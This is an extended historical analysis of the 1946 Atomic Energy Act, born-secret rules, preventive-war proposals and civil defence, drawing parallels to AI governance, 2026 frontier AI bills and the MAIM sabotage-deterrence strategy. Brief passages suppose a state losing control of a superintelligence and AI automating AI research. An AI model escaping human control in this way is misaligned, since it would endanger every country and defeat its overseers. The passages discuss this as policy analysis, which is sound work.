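The Act required anyone who already owned fissile material to give it up in return for compensation. An owner who thought the commission's price was too low could take half the money at once and sue for more. There was little to seize because the Manhattan Project had paid for nearly everything, and the Act transferred the project's property to the commission.

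Before licensing any industrial use of atomic energy, the commission had to send the president a report on the probable social, political, economic and international effects. The president would pass it to Congress, which then had ninety days in session to object. Congress admitted in the Act's opening section that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that it would have to revise the law from time to time.

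The patent rules were unusual for a country whose constitution protects inventors. Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, revoked existing ones, and promised to compensate their holders. Inventors had to describe such inventions to the commission within sixty days unless they had applied for a patent. Patents on peaceful uses remained valid, but if the commission judged one important enough, it could use the invention and let its licensees do so for a reasonable royalty.

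Any later treaty or agreement that Congress approved would override every conflicting provision of the Act, so the United States could still have handed its plants to an Atomic Development Authority if the talks in New York had succeeded.

### The commission, the military and the president

The five commissioners were civilians, but the director of their weapons division had to be a serving or retired officer. The Military Liaison Committee could see everything the commission did that related to weapons. If it objected to a decision, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and either could take the dispute to the president, who made the final decision. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives supervised the commission, which had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

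The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act contains nothing about using nuclear weapons. Even so, people often cite the Act as the legal basis for the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. It lets the president order the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, but this determines only who holds them. Truman feared that the military might use the weapons too soon and left almost all of them with the commission. He said, "Why, that's enough to wipe out a good part of the world," after a May 1948 briefing on the larger stockpile that new designs would allow, according to an account in CrimeReads.

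President Dwight Eisenhower and his successors gave the military nearly all of the bombs, so civilian custody lasted only a few years. Officers still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use them. This presidential control became permanent, although Congress had never written it into the Act.

### Restricted Data

Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" on how to make or use atomic weapons, produce fissile material or generate power from it, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. This information was therefore secret by default, whereas officials usually make a document secret only after deciding that its release would do harm. Wellerstein, whose blog *Restricted Data* takes its name from the term, notes on its *About the blog* page that Congress deliberately chose "all data" rather than "all data created by the government".

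The law itself classified atomic information, so the commission could release it but had no need to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design without seeing a government document would have produced Restricted Data. Publishing it with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation was a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the physicist intended to help a foreign nation. The death penalty required intent to injure the United States and a jury's recommendation.

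Wellerstein thinks the clause is probably unconstitutional, and that its drafters did not consider private discoveries because the government had a monopoly on the field. The government has seldom tried to enforce it against outsiders. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed, and 3,000 printed copies were destroyed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges at the commission's request. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused to withdraw an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government won a preliminary injunction, but it dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. No higher court has ruled on whether the government can make a private citizen's idea secret.

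The secrecy rule could also be inconvenient for the government. In 1951 the government declassified implosion, the method of compressing plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, because prosecutors wanted to use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in their spying trial. Officials had once listed implosion among the facts they would never release.

### The break with Britain

Britain had a claim on American atomic help that most of Congress knew nothing about. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill merged the British effort into the Manhattan Project. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In return, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.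 In a secret agreement at Hyde Park in 1944, the two men promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat.

The Act made it impossible to keep the wartime promises, because only agreements that Congress approved in future could override its rules. It banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with any nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred Americans from taking part in making fissile material abroad, and its penalties for giving Restricted Data to a foreign nation made no exception for allies. McMahon later said he would have written the law differently had he known about the promises.

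The Act probably completed a break with Britain that had already begun. In April 1946, Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the United States was not obliged to help Britain build an atomic plant. Attlee's government also started its own research and planned a reactor before the Act passed. But the law removed any prospect that Truman would change his mind, and in January 1947 Attlee and a few senior ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

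Leading senators learned of the Quebec Agreement's consent clause that spring and were appalled. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto and let the United States have all the Congo's uranium for two years, in exchange for limited technical information. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Several of the scientists who built it had worked at Los Alamos, so American law could not keep what they had learned there from Britain.

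Congress loosened the ban slowly. Congress's October 1951 amendment, *Public Law 235* (1951), let the president share some information on reactors and on making fissile material if the National Security Council recommended it in writing, but it still excluded weapon designs. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, another amendment allowed exchanges of weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified at once, and its cooperation with the United States has continued ever since. For twelve years, the policy had withheld help that Britain wanted, and the 1958 amendment then rewarded Britain for making progress without it.

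### Secrecy inside the government

Secrecy also kept American war planners from knowing how many atomic bombs their country had. The atomic war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs and allowed for losing up to 35% of the bombers on the way, but the official count for the end of 1945 was two bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* explains that the planners had no reliable information about the stockpile. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947, it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

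This ignorance began with Groves's wartime rules, which the Act made permanent, and it lasted for years. The New York Review of Books recalls that in 1949, when Kennan was advising the Secretary of State on whether to build a hydrogen bomb, he neither knew nor asked how many atomic bombs the country had. Without that figure, no one could judge whether American forces relied too much on the bomb, or whether the monopoly gave diplomats as much bargaining power as they supposed.

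Rigid secrecy had slowed the Manhattan Project as well. Quist reports that Groves's rule of confining each person to one task caused a significant delay in at least one case, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge. Civilian scientists under Bush had adopted the practice in 1940 to convince the armed services that professors could keep a secret, though Quist notes that the Army is commonly believed to have invented it.

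### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can point to graphite, which shows how valuable a single measurement can be to a rival who lacks it. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split uranium more readily. In 1940 American measurements showed that graphite would make an excellent one. Szilard had been urging physicists to keep such results out of the journals, and they withheld this one without any government order. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if they had read the American paper. Some historians are less sure, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurements.

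Congress also had a reasonable answer to the scientists. Weapons, power and basic research overlapped so much that nobody could predict which results would matter, and a mistaken disclosure could not be undone. Compartmentalization limited the damage from espionage in Canada, where the spies knew little. Britain's experience suggests that secrecy delayed countries without agents in the American project, since even with Los Alamos veterans, Britain needed more than five years to build a bomb. If Stalin believed the American arsenal was large, secrecy was also useful because he could not learn from a newspaper that it was not.

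The last argument is weaker than it looks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets American production figures and a description of the plutonium bomb, so Moscow may have known more about the size of the stockpile than the American officers who planned to use it. The graphite case supports withholding a particular result from a particular enemy for a few years, but it gives much less support to a permanent rule that covers "all data". The physicists of 1940 withheld their result without such a rule.

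### Private industry returns in 1954

The government loosened state ownership sooner than secrecy. By the early 1950s companies wanted to build power reactors, and Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and run reactors under a federal licence. Congress declared in the Act's first sentence that atomic energy was "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and leased it to operators.

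The Restricted Data category remained, but the commission could now publish anything in it that posed no "undue risk", whereas before it had to be sure that publication would have no adverse effect. The commission also created permits that gave companies access to secret information for civilian work. The category is still in force after eighty years. In June 2001 the Department of Energy applied it to privately developed work on enriching uranium with lasers.

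### Proposals for a state AI project

Some people expect the US government to take over frontier AI as it took over atomic energy. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the best-known version of this prediction, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He thinks the government must, and inevitably will, forbid private work on the most powerful systems and put trillions of dollars into its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028.

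Winter and Bullock doubt his timing and dislike the idea of a government improvising such a project at the last minute. They would hold off on restrictive rules and spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, so that officials could act competently if needed. One of their reasons is that regulations are hard to undo, which the history of the 1946 Act only partly supports. Congress reversed the ban on private reactors within eight years, once an industry wanted it gone, but no comparable lobby has ever formed against the Restricted Data rules.

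The Act is a poor model for taking over an industry because the private business it banned barely existed. In 1946 the government already had the plants, the material and the contractors. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the chips they use often belong to other companies. Under the 1946 rule, the government would immediately have to pay half of what it judged the companies to be worth and fight over the rest in court. It would be cheaper for existing AI companies to work under government contract, as General Electric did when it ran Hanford, which the commission owned. But the companies' staff would still hold the knowledge, and they could resign.

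Secrecy would also come late for AI, which Zaidi and Dafoe observe is more international, more widely held and more public than atomic technology was. A born-secret rule could cover a new training method, but not the published research behind it or the models anyone can already download. It would also apply to thousands of private researchers from the first day, a situation that the drafters of the 1946 clause overlooked and the courts have never resolved.

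### The bills of 2026

Congress is considering something closer to the 1954 Act, under which private firms own the technology and a federal agency supervises them. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend that model in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), and credit a single federal regulator with helping the United States lead in nuclear technology safely. They do not mention that the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, a defect that was the main reason Congress split up the agency in 1974.

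Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, explains that officials could suspend a model's development or deployment, and that federal law would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

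By December there were three main proposals, none of them law. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models, and that none would now override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties without being told to.

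The regulator would start from a weaker position than the commission did in 1954. A company that wanted a reactor then needed the government's fuel and secrets, and it accepted inspection in exchange. An AI company doesn't need the government to supply its materials or knowledge. It also knows far more about its models than any official does, so a regulator would depend on what the company chose to show.

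METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it used Anthropic's internal data for "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

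That is Szilard's argument about graphite, and it may be right. But in 1946 Congress gave a public commission the power to release atomic secrets, and gave eighteen of its own members a right to know what the commission was doing. Anthropic itself decided what to withhold, though it has a large commercial interest in the matter, and no committee of Congress has a standing right to see what it withheld. METR did see the evidence before publishing its estimate, while the war planners of 1946 had no such access to information about the stockpile.

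The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, which would come closest to restoring that right. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the pace METR estimated, the models would improve as much in that time as they used to in three years.

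## Proposals for preventive war against the Soviet Union and China

Even if the Atomic Energy Act kept American knowledge at home, Soviet scientists could work out the same things for themselves. Some Americans, and a few people in Britain, wanted to stop the Soviet project by force while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. This would have been a preventive war, meaning an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability when that rival is not about to attack.

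"Preventive war" covered three proposals that people often conflated. The first was an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy or face war, the second was a strike limited to Soviet atomic facilities, and the third was a general war to destroy the Soviet Union's power to fight. Supporters of one proposal did not always want the others, because an ultimatum might have worked without fighting, while a limited strike could easily have grown into a general war.

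### Generals and officials

In a paper for Congress in January 1946, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Groves saw only two choices: an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. He also wrote that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy the atomic plants of any nation it did not fully trust before they became a threat. He described a limited strike, but stated it as a principle and named no date or target.

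Several senior air force generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force. Their theory of air power held that no defence could stop every bomber, so it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). General Orvil Anderson, main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, went further. He argued that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, which would make bombing its arms factories in peacetime an act of self-defence.

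A similar idea reached Truman in 1947. A board that had evaluated the Bikini tests concluded that the United States should revise its traditional view of what counts as aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this, but bracketed the relevant paragraphs because the decision was political. In a covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wrote that these paragraphs called for a law making it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The word made the proposal sound more familiar than it was, since retaliation normally follows an attack. Truman did not take up the proposal, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

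Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly argued for preventive war in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. He told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech, but Matthews stayed in office until the following year. Anderson, as head of the Air War College, had lectured on air strategy along similar lines since 1947, but the air force chief of staff removed him after he recommended preventive war in an interview soon after Matthews's speech.

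### Russell and other outsiders

Some writers outside government were more specific. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), the political scientist James Burnham called for subversion to bring down the Soviet state and, if that failed, air strikes on Soviet military targets. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. If it refused, the United States would carry out a limited strike, using atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities.

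The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the most famous advocate of preventive war, though scholars still dispute what he proposed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, sorts Russell's statements by whether they made an attack conditional on the Soviet Union refusing an ultimatum, and whether Russell expected it to refuse.

| Date | What Russell said | Whether he expected Moscow to give way |
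|---|---|---|
| September 1945, private letter | An American war for world empire could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | No ultimatum involved |
| 1945–1947, speeches and articles | Threaten war unless Moscow accepts international control | Usually yes |
| March 1948, article | The same threat | Offered no opinion |
| May 1948, letter to Walter Marseille | The same threat | No |
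| November 1948, talk at Westminster School | If Soviet policy did not change, war before a Soviet bomb would be better than war after it, or submission | Unclear |

Perkins concludes that Russell never called for an unconditional attack, and that only his letter to Marseille recommended a threat he expected to end in war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought the distinction between a conditional threat and an attack hardly mattered, because an ultimatum requiring a country to give up its sovereignty is close to a declaration of war. Perkins replies that Russell wanted Moscow to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep socialism. Perkins is right about the wording, but Stalin's government regarded foreign inspectors as a danger to its survival, so it might not have seen the demand as limited.

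Russell made the dispute worse by contradicting himself. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. His biographer Ronald Clark suspected a cover-up. Perkins thinks the early denials were accurate, because Russell was denying only that he had urged an immediate attack. But Perkins suspects that Russell later blurred the record to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille. Russell also said in the 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". This is the weak point in Perkins's defence, because a person who sincerely threatens war has accepted war as a possible result, even if he thinks it unlikely.

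Perkins also contrasts Russell with the American military, citing its secret war plans to argue that it advocated surprise nuclear attack from 1946 to 1950. The plans are poor evidence for this because, as Gentile describes them, they set out how to fight a total war with an early atomic offensive, and preventive war never became official policy.

### Testing the argument for war

The argument assumed that war with the Soviet Union was likely sooner or later, that the American advantage was shrinking, that an attack would remove the danger, and that its consequences would be bearable. All four assumptions had to be true, because the attacker would be starting a war to prevent one that might never happen.

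An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to justify a preventive attack. Suppose a war now would do 1 unit of damage and a later war between two nuclear powers would do 10. If the later war has a 50% chance of happening and an attack now has a 20% chance of preventing it, the attack prevents 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 unit of damage on average, as much as it causes. If either probability were lower, it would be better to wait. An ultimatum strengthens the case for acting now because no one would die if the Soviet Union surrendered, so it mattered a great deal whether Russell was right that Moscow would yield.

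Russell thought that history made a war between the superpowers close to inevitable. American military studies found that Soviet leaders would avoid a major war for several years, and would start one only if they misjudged the risks. No such war happened, and a book excerpt published by VPM (2006), an American public broadcaster, treats this as a complete victory for containment. Under that policy, the United States resisted Soviet expansion and waited for the Soviet system to decay. This was harder than it looks in hindsight, since the superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and the outcome does not prove that the danger was small in 1948.

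The claim that the American advantage was shrinking was true of the monopoly but misleading about military strength. The United States had fewer than 200 bombs when the monopoly ended in 1949, and its arsenal then grew much faster than the Soviet one for several years. Its best chance of winning an atomic war therefore came after the Soviet Union had the bomb. Before that, the officials who could have ordered an attack saw no urgency. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956, and many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme for detecting Soviet tests.

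An attack in the 1940s would probably have failed. The United States had very few bombs and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered, and American planners had so little intelligence that they struggled to choose targets of any kind. In 1949 the Harmon report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It also warned that the attacks might unify the population and increase its will to fight. Even a perfect strike on the reactors would have left the mines and many of the scientists, so the United States would have had to occupy the country or be ready to attack again every few years.

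A preventive war against the Soviet Union would have harmed mainly people outside the United States. The Soviet Union could not yet bomb the United States, but it had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers on the European continent. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that millions of Soviet people and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies would have died, though they admit that these estimates are crude and lack a clear source.

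American voters had just forced a rapid demobilisation and did not want another major war. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, considers moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Military weakness would have been reason enough not to attack in 1947, but it became a poorer explanation for the government's continued refusal as the arsenal grew.

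### The reviews of 1950 to 1955

In January 1950, after the Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered a review of American aims in peace and war. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which Nitze headed, carried out the review. It led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), which is best known for recommending a huge military build-up but also considered preventive war as a separate option and rejected it. Nitze and his colleagues expected that Moscow would not surrender after an atomic attack and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would corrode American morale.

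Eisenhower reopened the question when he took office in January 1953. In July three teams presented rival strategies to the National Security Council in an exercise called Project Solarium, according to the *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953). One team favoured forcing back Soviet power, even at a greater risk of general war. In August the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device.

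In September 1953, after that test, Eisenhower raised the idea of preventive war with his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that if the burden of deterrence became intolerable, the government might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing a 1990 article by the historians Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike after the test. They must be mistaken, because Truman had been out of office for seven months, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission sent his assessment of Soviet thermonuclear capabilities to Eisenhower (Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*). The historian Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) showed that worry about the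 shifting nuclear balance was widespread in Washington in these years.

The council argued about this balance on 24 November 1954 (National Security Council, 1954). Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the Chiefs could guarantee success in a war before the Soviet Union achieved "atomic plenty", but not afterwards. He predicted a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States kept merely reacting to Communist moves. Dulles answered that only action against Russia itself could stop the growth of Soviet atomic power, and that the Chiefs had not suggested how to do it. Eisenhower asked impatiently where and how the country was supposed to become more dynamic. Radford wanted the United States to take greater risks but would not recommend war, and he offered no other way to preserve the American lead.

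A draft policy that the National Security Council (1954) circulated in December stated that the United States could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces only by agreement or by large-scale military action, and that starting such action was "not an acceptable course" for the country or its major allies. The draft therefore rejected "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Some of its drafters gave the further reason that Soviet leaders who expected an American attack might decide to attack first. The final policy, which Eisenhower approved in January 1955, kept this rejection, and a later National Security Council report extended it to Chinese military power.

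### China's programme, 1963–1964

The case for striking China looked stronger than the case for attacking the Soviet Union ever had, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and had quarrelled openly with Moscow, its only powerful ally. President John F. Kennedy feared that even a small Chinese arsenal would be very dangerous. In the spring of 1963 the Joint Chiefs examined measures against China's nuclear programme, ranging from diplomatic pressure to air attack. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban treaty, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

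Under President Lyndon Johnson, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, since the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger. He also concluded that an unprovoked attack would do serious political damage to the United States, and that China could rebuild. On 15 September 1964 the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the options of striking China's nuclear plants if war broke out for some other reason, and of acting jointly with Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, then sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took it for granted that China would get the bomb.

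China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In late August, American intelligence had estimated that a test was unlikely before the end of the year because China would not have enough fissile material. The analysts had been looking for plutonium, but the bomb used uranium-235. An attack on the reactor they were watching would have missed the source of the first Chinese bomb. The United States had reconnaissance satellites and thousands of nuclear weapons, but it did not know which plant was most important to China's bomb program.

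### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The closest counterpart in AI governance is a plan for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

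Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If the state loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others. Either way, its rivals have a reason to disable the project. They would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this deterrence already exists, because sabotage is relatively easy and a data centre buried deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

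"Superintelligence Strategy" cites Russell and the American deliberations over China as examples of what leaders consider when a rival is rising. It says that Russell proposed preventive strikes but omits his ultimatum, although its own plan, MAIM, contains something like it. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, much as Eliot wanted to use the threat of bombing to win acceptance of the Baruch Plan. In the 1940s, however, the leading country would have attacked the one behind it, while MAIM mainly offers the country behind a way to stop the leader, as if Stalin had been able to threaten Oak Ridge.

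To keep the threat from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which response would follow which provocation, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They regard the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence would require each side to know which activities are forbidden, be able to see them, and believe that its rival is able and willing to act. A nuclear attack would be unmistakable, but a country might approach superintelligence without crossing any visible line. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear AI taking over AI research. In October 2026, METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at that one company. A foreign intelligence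 service would have to steal comparable evidence and agree on what it meant in time to act.

Good security would also weaken the threat of sabotage. The same paper points out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Such an agreement would work better for physical defences than for computer security, which every company needs against ordinary criminals.

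Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear destruction. A country that loses a training run can repair the damage and start again with better protection, so a government that badly wants superintelligence may accept the loss. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues (2022) that would instead use deterrence to protect essential AI infrastructure, by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks it. A country that adopted both policies would threaten to attack its rival's data centres and to punish any attack on its own, and its rival could do the same.

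The claim that time to act was running out, one of the four behind preventive war, applies more strongly to AI, where a lead of months may matter as much as four years did in the 1940s. Targets are also easier to find, since satellites can see the largest data centres, though an attack on one would not destroy copies of the model weights held elsewhere. The main obstacle is the risk of retaliation. The United States declined to bomb China's plants even when China had no nuclear weapons. Now that both countries have them, either would find it hard to make a credible threat to bomb the other's data centres. Covert sabotage is more credible because governments have done it, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment and delayed Iran's programme but did not end it.

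*AI 2040* proposes putting new data centres in third countries, which would make a threat to bomb them more credible and an attack less likely to start a nuclear war. The two governments would still have to agree beforehand on what would justify an attack.

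## Dispersing cities and building shelters

The United States could also try to limit the damage from an atomic attack by moving people and factories out of its big cities or by building shelters. Both measures needed money from Congress and the cooperation of companies, mayors and householders, but not Soviet consent or an American act of war.

### The plan to empty the cities

According to a newspaper report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that he estimated the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to relocate its industry and population, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. He concluded that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an atomic arms race.

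In April 1946, the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller, all at the University of Chicago, published a plan for dispersing cities in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The details here come from a summary by Ptak (2010), a bookseller who considers the plan an unspeakably bad idea. Everyone in a city of more than 50,000 people would move to new towns built along the lines of a rough grid across the country. Builders would put up 20 million homes, and industry would go underground where possible. The work would take ten years and cost about $200 billion, close to a year's national output. The three would have liked underground cities too, but thought them too expensive.

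The towns would lie along lines because one bomb can destroy less of a long, thin city. Suppose a bomb destroys everything within a mile and a half. If it hit the centre of a city three miles square, it would destroy about 79% of the city. A city of the same area that is one mile wide and nine miles long would lose about a third.

Ptak doubts that the country had enough construction workers. American builders put up about 15 million homes in the 1950s, which makes the proposed number less absurd, but they built them where people wanted to live. The cost estimate looks far too low, because it comes to $10,000 for each new home, roughly the price of a house at the time, and leaves nothing for factories, railways or water mains.

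Dispersal had worked in Germany during the war. Galison's *War against the Center* describes how the Germans split their aircraft factories among hundreds of sites, many in forest clearings, and increased airframe production in 1944 despite heavy bombing. The American officials who studied the results also noticed that the main factories in Hiroshima stood on the edge of the city and escaped serious damage. But the Germans had dispersed their factories by compulsion, in wartime, and partly with forced labour.

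### Truman's policy on factories and offices

The government began by advising companies to spread out their plants. In September 1948 the National Security Resources Board, which planned for wartime mobilisation, told them that this would help the plants survive an atomic attack. Few companies followed the advice. In *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, Truman (1951) complained that companies were still spending about $18 billion a year on plants and equipment, largely in areas that were already industrial.

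In July 1951 members of Congress from New England, the Middle Atlantic states and the Great Lakes defeated an attempt by Albert Rains, an Alabama congressman, to force new defence plants into less populated inland areas. Truman issued his own policy in August, dropping the part that had most alarmed the industrial states. He left existing factories where they were and asked only that new ones be built some 10 to 20 miles from crowded districts, within the same local market. Time nevertheless described the policy as an attempt to reverse Congress's decision.

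Truman's main inducement was a tax rule. A company with a certificate that its plant was necessary for defence could write off the cost over five years, whereas Time reported that the usual period was as long as fifty. For a $10 million plant that would otherwise have been written off over twenty years, the company could deduct $2 million a year from its taxable income instead of $500,000. At a tax rate of 50%, it would pay $3.75 million less tax over the first five years and make up the difference later, which was in effect an interest-free loan from the government. Truman also wanted to favour dispersed sites in defence contracts and, as far as practicable, to reserve scarce building materials and emergency loans for dispersed plants.

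To qualify for the tax relief, communities had to map their own target zones. Local planners moved a transparent four-mile circle over a map and marked every position where it enclosed 16,000 workers in important industries or 200,000 residents. They joined the centres of these circles to outline a "potential A-bomb target zone", then drew a line ten miles outside it, beyond which new plants were supposed to be built. Galison reports that projects worth $30 billion had qualified by June 1955. That figure does not measure how many plants would otherwise have been built in a city, because a company that already wanted cheap land on the outskirts could collect the same relief.

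Truman had less success dispersing the government's own offices. He asked Congress for money to build federal offices about 20 miles outside Washington and move thousands of employees there, so that one bomb could not destroy the whole government. Some members wanted the jobs to go to their own regions instead, and the plan failed in 1951. A few agencies moved separately. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, moved to Germantown, Maryland, in 1958, partly to be out of range of a bomb dropped on the capital.

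### Shelters and the money for them

Truman signed the Federal Civil Defense Act in January 1951. It gave the new Federal Civil Defense Administration the job of planning, advising and sharing costs, and left most of the responsibility to states and cities. Congress then refused most of the money the agency requested.

| Proposal | Requested | Voted |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defence budgets, 1951–1953 | About $1.5 billion | About $150 million |
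| The Gaither panel's fallout shelters, 1957 | $22.5 billion | Nothing, since Eisenhower did not ask Congress for it |
| Kennedy's first shelter programme, summer 1961 | $207 million | $207 million |
| Kennedy's civil defence budget for the following year | $695 million | Less than a fifth |

The largest proposal came from a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, which the National Security Council had set up in April 1957 to study shelters. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, more than ninety people took part. The panel gave the Council its secret report that November, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published the report in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The panel's first priority was protecting American bombers and missiles, but it also recommended shelters against fallout, the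 radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion can spread over hundreds of miles.

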